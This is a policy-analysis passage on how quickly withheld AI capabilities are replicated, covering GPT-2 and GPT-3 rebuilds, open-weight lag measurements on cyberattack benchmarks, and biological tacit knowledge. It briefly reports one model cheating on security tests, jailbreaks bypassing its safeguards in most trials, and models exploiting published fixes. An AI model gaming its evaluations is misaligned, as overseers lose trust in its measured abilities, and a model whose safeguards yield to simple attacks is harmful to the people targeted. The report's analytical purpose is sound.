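Rivals also gain from knowing that a result is possible. After one developer announces a strong model, others know that an investment in building one is likely to succeed, much as governments knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work.

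### How outsiders rebuilt GPT-2

In June 2019, four months after OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt it. He told Shevlane that the work had taken about 200 hours, although he had never used the software or the type of chip before. OpenAI had published code describing the model's structure, which Leahy thought was about 80 per cent of what he needed. Google gave him free computing that he valued at around $43,000.

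Leahy's model was much worse than OpenAI's. Another researcher who had trained a similar model thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data. Leahy planned to publish the weights anyway. He changed his mind when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued that developers of more dangerous models would one day need a norm of caution, and that publishing the weights would undermine it.

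In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full-size GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. Their version scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model on most standard tests, but better than its second largest. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of the same kind.

Google had given the Brown students free computing too. One of them told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish papers that showed off its chips. A company that sells computing may therefore provide the computing for a replication that the original developer would rather prevent. OpenAI's secrecy also made the project more attractive to Leahy, who said that putting something off limits makes it more enticing.

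### GPT-3 and the barrier of scale

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Leahy tried again, this time with a volunteer group called EleutherAI. He found the engineering hard but manageable for five to ten good people. Access to chips was the bigger problem. Google could not lend the group enough, and when the cloud company CoreWeave offered to buy more, a worldwide shortage delayed delivery. In February 2022 EleutherAI published a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

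One person at OpenAI told Shevlane that the compute needed to train GPT-3 would hold off other developers for "a year, at best". DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Outsiders could not get the weights of an equally good model until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
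| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

These figures are rough, and GPT-3's final training run plausibly cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. Most of the saving came from better hardware, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's.

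OPT-175B was not fully open, because Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied and qualified. The model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks when given no examples, but did worse than GPT-3 when both were given a few. Later in 2022, the BigScience project published BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. In November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was yet clearly better than GPT-3.

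The 23 months are also a poor measure of how hard it was to replicate GPT-3, because few people tried. Cottier knew of only one other group, EleutherAI, that had explicitly set out to do so. Most developers with enough money preferred to build something new.

### Compute against skill

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by finding people with the right expertise. He estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with a plausible range of 3 to 81 times. But salaries understate the value of skill, because a team may be unable to hire the right people at any salary it can offer.

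A shortage of chips or engineers doesn't explain the timing of the strongest rivals, DeepMind and Google, which already had both. Cottier thought they mainly lacked the insight that scaling up would work so well. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up both developers' work by about six months. OpenAI kept the weights, but the evidence in its paper was probably more useful to these two competitors than the weights would have been.

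Cottier also modelled how far skill can replace money. Suppose a training run needs Q operations, each of which costs C at the standard rental price on a perfectly efficient chip. The whole project then needs a computing budget of

B = K · Q · C · D / U

where U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves, K allows for experiments and failed runs, and D is the price the team pays as a fraction of the standard one. For GPT-3 on the chips of 2022, Q · C came to about $816,000. Cottier's examples of a leading laboratory and a less experienced team give very different budgets.

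| | Leading laboratory | Less experienced team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of theoretical speed (U) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total compute as a multiple of the final run (K) | 2 | 5 |
| Price relative to standard rental (D) | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Budget (B) | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

The less experienced team needs almost nine times as much money. It pays 2.1 times as much for its chips because it rents them, and the remaining factor of about four comes from wasting more of each chip's time and needing more attempts. Cottier's rounded estimates were about $2 million for one of the top laboratories and $10 million for four people with two years of relevant experience between them. He admitted that the model was too simple. But it suggests that a team short of tacit skill can often compensate by buying extra compute, which makes replication more expensive but still possible. Dennis reached much the same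 conclusion about nuclear weapons when he called a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower".

### A logbook of failures

Much of the skill in training a large model is recognising what has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Meta documented many of these problems and decisions. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months in which hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When the model's errors suddenly grew, the team learned to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm, but abandoned it when it soon stopped making progress.

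Meta published its full day-to-day logbook alongside OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explained that this would make it easier for other researchers to build on the work.

A logbook like this would have helped Collins's laser builders, because it includes the failures that published articles leave out and so gives the reader some of what a visitor to the laboratory would have seen. But it covers only one model on one kind of chip, and readers have to judge whether their own problem is the same one. A team with the logbook probably makes fewer expensive mistakes, but it still needs experienced engineers.

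### From o1 to R1

Another developer matched the next large advance much faster. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but kept the weights, the details of the method and the model's full reasoning private. DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

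DeepSeek already had V3, a strong general model, and needed only to train it to reason. It later said the extra training cost about $294,000, not counting V3. Developers who followed GPT-3 had to pay for a complete training run of record size, but a new method for improving an existing model is cheap to copy once someone works it out. Distillation may also have helped, but nobody has shown how much.

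OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before September, so its real lead was longer than 130 days. But outsiders had no access to o1 before then, so for them OpenAI was the only provider of this capability for a very short time. R1 is also the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise, because DeepSeek published both the weights and an account of how it trained them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

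The hardest recent test is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

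Anthropic was trying to give defenders more time. It wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity benchmarks, and some sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI had too little time to build GPT-5.5 in response, so the two companies had almost certainly been approaching the same capability independently, regardless of how securely Anthropic kept its weights.

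Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a flaw, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

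The models had looked level partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which hid a difference that newer, harder tests revealed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack simulated company networks without active defences. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, in three of ten attempts.

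So the jump in exploiting flaws was real. Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's central estimates, but the ranges overlap and the lead could have been much shorter.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had just given away a great deal of computing for finding flaws, and older models might have found as many with the same amount of computing. In curl, heavily audited software that transfers data over the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

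### Could small open models do the same?

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, made a stronger claim. It gave small, cheap models, some of them open-weight, the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its most publicised flaws. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that these models recovered much of the same analysis. If they could do everything Mythos Preview did, the first premise would fail as well, because nobody would need the withheld weights.

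Critics usually object that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models, because finding a flaw in a million lines of code is much harder than recognising it in a short extract. They also say that some of the prompts contained hints. AISLE itself described the tests as "narrower probes" rather than a search of whole programs.

The other difficulty is false alarms. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models recognised the flaw in 18 cases out of 18, but also produced false positives in 12 out of 18. If a program had 1,000 extracts and only one contained a flaw, a model with those error rates would find it but also report about 666 flaws that did not exist, and someone would have to check them all. Epoch AI thought that much of Mythos Preview's practical advantage came from raising fewer false alarms and better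 judging which flaws were serious.

AISLE has better evidence from its complete product, which combines several models with software that directs and checks them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had found one. This supports the view that good scaffolding can make up for a weaker model in finding flaws. It is not evidence that small open models can do so alone, because AISLE's product also uses closed-weight models. The Decoder noted that two reports on small models' abilities both left open whether Mythos still had an advantage in building working attacks.

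Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did little to contain the ability to find flaws, since much of that ability had spread before April. It did delay public access to a better tool for exploiting them.

### The general release in June

Anthropic ended that period itself on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, when it put Fable 5 on general sale with its filters and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected customers. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

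Three days later Anthropic switched both off under the US government's order. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Older models remained on sale, and Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that a company could still find plenty of flaws in its own code with GPT, Gemini or Claude Opus.

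Since the general release, Anthropic has relied on filters and on checking who its customers are to keep the most dangerous uses from the public. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for models with fewer restrictions. These controls are looser than the containment it began with in April, and they work only as long as other developers of equally capable models do something similar.

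### Is compute the fissile material of AI?

Compute could be a bigger barrier to replicating AI models than know-how, as uranium and plutonium arguably are for nuclear weapons. It was the largest cost in the cases Cottier studied, and a chip shortage delayed EleutherAI even though engineers were available. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can restrict their sale.

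The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek still trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and that the United States banned a year after the first controls. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Within weeks, it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 despite the controls.

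Export controls on advanced chips may have slowed replication by Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Leading Chinese developers also spend far less on compute than Anthropic does. Nobody knows what they would have built with unrestricted access, and DeepSeek bought many of its chips before the rules covered them, so its success is weak evidence of how well strict controls would work over a longer period.

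The comparison with fissile material becomes less apt over time because the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling, while a bomb of a given design needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. In March 2022, DeepMind published a more efficient way of balancing a model's size against its training data. Cottier estimated that a developer using this method could match GPT-3 for about $1 million on rented chips, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's final training run. Frontier models cost more to train each year, but a model that is dangerous now will still be dangerous when many more developers can afford to build an equivalent.

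Google, despite its many chips, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, mainly because it had not made such models a priority. The delay is therefore weak evidence that scarce know-how is the main barrier. That view has some support from Cottier's cases, in which governments sometimes paid for computing but built none of the models themselves. But know-how spreads through papers, free software and people changing jobs, none of which chip export licences affect.

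Compute is probably a stronger barrier than expertise for developers that already employ experienced engineers, including the leading Chinese developers. A criminal group or a small state lacks both and would do better to wait for someone else to publish model weights. Neither compute nor expertise has held back the few companies at the frontier for more than a matter of months.

### Rivals that also withhold

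Replication does not by itself make a capability widely available. Cottier counted nine models comparable to GPT-3 that other developers built before OPT-175B, and none had widely accessible weights. DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by an estimated nine months. OpenAI likewise withheld the weights of GPT-5.5, so two companies had the capability instead of one, and both could still monitor their customers.

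Each additional developer makes containment more fragile. Its servers are another target for thieves, its customers may distil its model, and its managers may decide to publish the weights. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance per year of letting its weights out, the chance of no release in a given year would be 90 per cent with one developer and 59 per cent with five.

Companies differ widely in how likely they are to release their models' weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release the weights of strong models as part of their business, so the fourth premise fails once any of them catches up with the American developers, however careful those developers have been.

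## How long withholding delays wider access

Most capabilities of closed-weight models have later appeared in models that anyone can download. The case for withholding weights depends on this lag being long enough to matter and on someone using the time. Researchers who measured the lag in 2025 and 2026 got estimates ranging from two to ten months, but they tested different skills and did not all calculate the lag in the same way.

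### Computing a lag

An open-weight model's lag runs from the release of the first closed-weight model that did at least as well to the day the open-weight model's own weights became public. If s(M) is a model's score on some test and t(M) is its release date, the lag of an open-weight model O is

lag(O) = t(O) − min { t(C) : s(C) ≥ s(O) }

where C stands for any closed-weight model. The term after the minus sign is the earliest release date among the closed-weight models that scored as high as O or higher.

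*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed-weight and open-weight models using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The first closed-weight model on public sale to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By the same method, the lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

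These lags are measured at release and grow daily until the next release. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model available, and it was 93 days behind.

The length of the delay also depends on which end date is used. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 24 October, 11 days before it published the weights. The later date is the right one for assessing containment, because until then Moonshot could still monitor users or switch the model off.

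Another method fixes a score and records when a closed-weight model and then an open-weight model first pass it. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, applies this method to OpenAI's closed-weight o1-preview and the open-weight R1, and discusses whether to assign the gap to the date when the first model passed the score or the date when the second did. The choice matters for planning because every published lag describes the past. No one knows how long today's best closed-weight model will stay unmatched until an open-weight model matches it.

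### Four months on short tasks, seven on long ones

The British institute AISI has made the most detailed measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

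AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, a lag of four months. It got about as far on the network as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI combines the two in its headline figure of four to seven months.

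DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, fits that range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it was at least seven months behind, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed-weight model at hacking even when it was new. The headline range describes the best open-weight model at the time, which is the one that matters for containment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

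In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months. The lag has probably shortened since, although the earlier and later ranges overlap slightly and each comes from a small number of models. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The number of steps a model completes also doesn't show, on its own, whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

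### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months, which is well within the earlier range, so the lag may not have grown.

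The lag varies widely around this kind of average. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed-weight model of the day, and the gap disappeared until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. But Raschka's index puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at release.

Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI also had to decide what counts as catching up. For its May estimate, it recalculated the index many times with resampled scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed-weight one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI replaced this lenient test with one that required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

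### Kimi K3 and the tests that followed

The lag seems to be longer in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched the closed-weight frontier of six to seven months earlier. Barry used the same index that Epoch AI had used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that a separate Lyptus Research study, using 291 tasks, found open models about 5.7 months behind.

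*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not close the gap, although it had looked like it might when it appeared in July.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
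| Exploits giving full control, out of 41 known browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent on the browser test as a whole, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent and reached step 11 of the network on average. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a few evaluations, so the comparison is rougher than AISI's own study.

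Such a wide difference in scores could still reflect a lag of only a few months. The frontier jumped in April, when Mythos Preview appeared, 100 days before K3, and a model that had not yet made the same jump would score far below the leaders. K3 did well on general tests but worse at attacks. It may have learned from models that filter out questions about attacks, which could explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

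The newest result is from December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that one network had live antivirus software on every machine. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later, on 4 November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

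Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Without that reduction, the model's lag in hacking might have been shorter. Part of a lag can therefore come from a developer's restraint, which another developer may not share. Even after the reduction, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks.

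| Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, many benchmarks | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| General, many benchmarks | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Hacking, British internal tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
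| Hacking, 291 tasks | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, about fifteen benchmarks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, three better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag can depend on the choice of benchmark. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 did not lag behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where it scored 84.5 per cent to Mythos 5's 83.8. But on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78.0, and in a six-hour trial on a third benchmark it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. CyberGym may no longer distinguish between the leading models, whose scores were within a point of one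 another.

Open-weight models take longer to catch up with closed models on long tasks than on short ones, and which lag matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a model to break into a network unaided needs it to carry out dozens of steps in a row. A skilled hacker who only wants help with particular steps benefits as soon as open-weight models catch up on short tasks, which happens about three months sooner according to AISI's figures.

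Developers who train towards well-known benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed-weight ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason. Few developers can have trained for Epoch AI's own test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on it (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). GLM-5.3 also cheated to get some of its correct answers in tests by the security company Irregular, although it succeeded at multistage attacks too (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

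Weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to get a model's best performance, can instead make the measured lag too long if testers take more trouble over closed-weight models. When Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Luck can also make the lag too long under the threshold method, because the first model to pass a score has often scored above its usual level by chance, and benchmarks usually include more closed-weight models than open-weight ones.

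The largest unknown is what developers have not released. All these figures start from a release date or an announcement, but developers can have a capability before then. Anthropic, for example, already had something better than Mythos 5 by mid-July. Epoch AI can't rate a model without public scores, and Raschka counts only models on public sale. The time between a developer having a capability and everyone having it is therefore longer than any figure in the table, though outsiders can't measure how much longer.

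For hacking, a lag of four to seven months is still fairly well supported. AISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research used different tests and each found a lag in that range for models released in 2026.

### What a lag means when progress is fast

How much a lag of a given number of months matters depends on how quickly models are improving. Suppose the best closed-weight models can complete tasks that double in length every D months, and open-weight models follow the same path L months later. The closed-weight models can then handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the doubling time on its mostly software tasks is about 3.6 months. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks.

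| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.3 |

If closed-weight models could do 20-hour tasks, the faster doubling time would imply that open-weight models could do tasks of about 5 to 9 hours. This is an illustration, since open-weight models may not improve in the same way and the doubling times come from different kinds of task.

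A lag can also shrink in months while the difference in ability grows, so a shorter lag doesn't prove that open-weight models are catching up. The middle of AISI's range for 2025 is eight months, which puts open-weight models behind by a factor of 2.6 if ability doubles every 5.7 months. The middle of its range for 2026 is 5.5 months, which puts them behind by a factor of 2.9 if the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

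The ratio often does not matter for containment, though, because with a steady lag, open-weight models still reach any given level of danger L months after closed-weight ones. For example, only closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, until the open-weight K3 did so in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI took this to mean that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders and raised no alarms.

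Individuals without expensive hardware wait only a little longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI paid about $85 for a full run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.5, and estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at their developers' prices. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though repeated runs help little if the model always stalls at the same step.

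The lag depends on more than one developer withholding its weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it could have made much of the same capability available to everyone then by publishing the weights.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the best test of whether anyone uses the time that withholding gains. The head start that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 ended either when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months later, or when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, after seven. Epoch AI's index favours the later date, because it places GLM-5.3's hacking ability level with the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers treat the release of GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues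 (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing model, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 highly capable.

By Anthropic's count, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the head start. The clearest example of the repairs is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without the withheld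 model.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety unless someone also fixes them. A developer has to write, test and release a fix, and users have to install it. The head start protects users only if they install the fix before attackers have a comparable tool.

Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox has about 200 million users and a well-organised security team, and many other programs get updates far more slowly. A surge of fixes like the one in April is therefore safest if the updates reach users while the strongest models are still closed.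 Once comparable open-weight models exist, defenders gain more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Would the world have coped without the delay?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an April release would have brought more attacks sooner, but no sudden change in the level of risk.

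A rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software such as GitLab followed, and some people called it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs, and cited a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

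GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months repairing important software with better models, so the quiet September could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. The bad October is also inconclusive, because the count of disclosures includes flaws found and reported by defenders as well as those found by attackers.

Withholding the best model delays the most capable attacks, but attackers still carry out weaker ones with open-weight models that are behind the frontier. In August, before Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

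The delay probably did some good. The thousands of flaws found are hard to dismiss. *A year to fix security*, a blog post by a programmer alarmed at how easily people can now run a smaller version of GLM-5.3, credits Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme with many useful repairs. How much harm these repairs prevented is unknown.

### Where defence takes longer than the lag

Software is a favourable case because a repair is easy to copy and can reach millions of machines in days. But hospitals and factories also run machines that their makers no longer update. Their owners may have to replace a machine to remove a flaw, and five months is not much time to do that.

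Defending against a new disease is harder than defending against hacking, because it takes years to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and set up systems to detect outbreaks. If that work takes five years, a six-month delay covers a tenth of it. Yet open-weight models may lag no further behind in biology than in hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends.

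Even where defence is slow, a delay makes people safer while it lasts. If no defence is ready when it ends, the delay has only postponed the risk. But if developers have repaired a flaw and users have updated by then, an attacker who gets the model later can't exploit that flaw, so part of the benefit is permanent.

### Defenders without the tool

The most common objection to restricted access is that it also keeps the tool from most of the people who need to defend themselves. Around fifty organisations had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but local hospitals, small software companies and most governments did not.

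Many of the defenders left out benefited anyway, because the selected organisations included the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, and a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it. Such repairs don't fix software that a company wrote for itself or a badly configured network, and no outside partner was going to look for those problems. The defenders left out could use older models and, after nine weeks, Fable 5, though filters can interfere with legitimate work, as they did for Hugging Face.

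Open-weight models remove this obstacle for everyone at once. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers, and Lambert thinks open models provide balance between the two. Defenders benefit more if they have staff who can run the model and act on what it finds, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

For defenders without early access, the lag is most useful as a warning. If a closed-weight model can break into a given kind of network today, AISI's figures suggest that a freely available one will be able to do the same in four to seven months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to get basic security in order and to use AI in their own defence, and much of that work doesn't require a frontier model. Defenders get this warning only if developers disclose what their models can do.

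## Whether AI systems lower the barrier of tacit knowledge

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the skill in its weights, but doing something dangerous may take other skills. A model can explain how to grow living cells in a dish, but its user still has to grow them. The spread of a model matters less than it seems to if the remaining skills are hard to learn, but if AI can teach them or make them unnecessary, a leaked model lets untrained people do much more. AI may also make AI easier to build, because a rival that can hand research work to a model needs fewer experienced engineers to match a developer that kept its weights private.

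### Explaining, coaching and doing

Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down. AI could lower the barrier it poses by putting the knowledge into words, coaching a novice who has no teacher, or doing the task itself so that no person needs the skill.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI can put tacit knowledge into words | Models correctly answer practical questions that experts answer from experience |
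| AI can coach a novice past the need for a teacher | In a controlled trial, novices with AI finish practical tasks that similar novices without it cannot |
| AI can do the task itself | A machine finishes the real task without a skilled person to set it up, supply it or repair it |

A model may be able to explain how to rescue a failing experiment, but that doesn't help a novice who hasn't noticed that the experiment is failing. A machine may also be able to do a task even though neither it nor its makers can explain how.

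### Why hands-on skill might limit biological weapons

Researchers have studied the tacit knowledge barrier most closely in biology. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) examines past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took years to move production of an existing weapon to a new plant, even though the plant had documents and experienced staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed.

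Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines a laboratory that built a virus from its published genetic sequence. Vogel found that the work relied on skills the laboratory had developed over many years, which suggests that the sequence alone would not be enough for others to repeat it. In 2014, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson brought this idea into the debate on the international ban on biological weapons.

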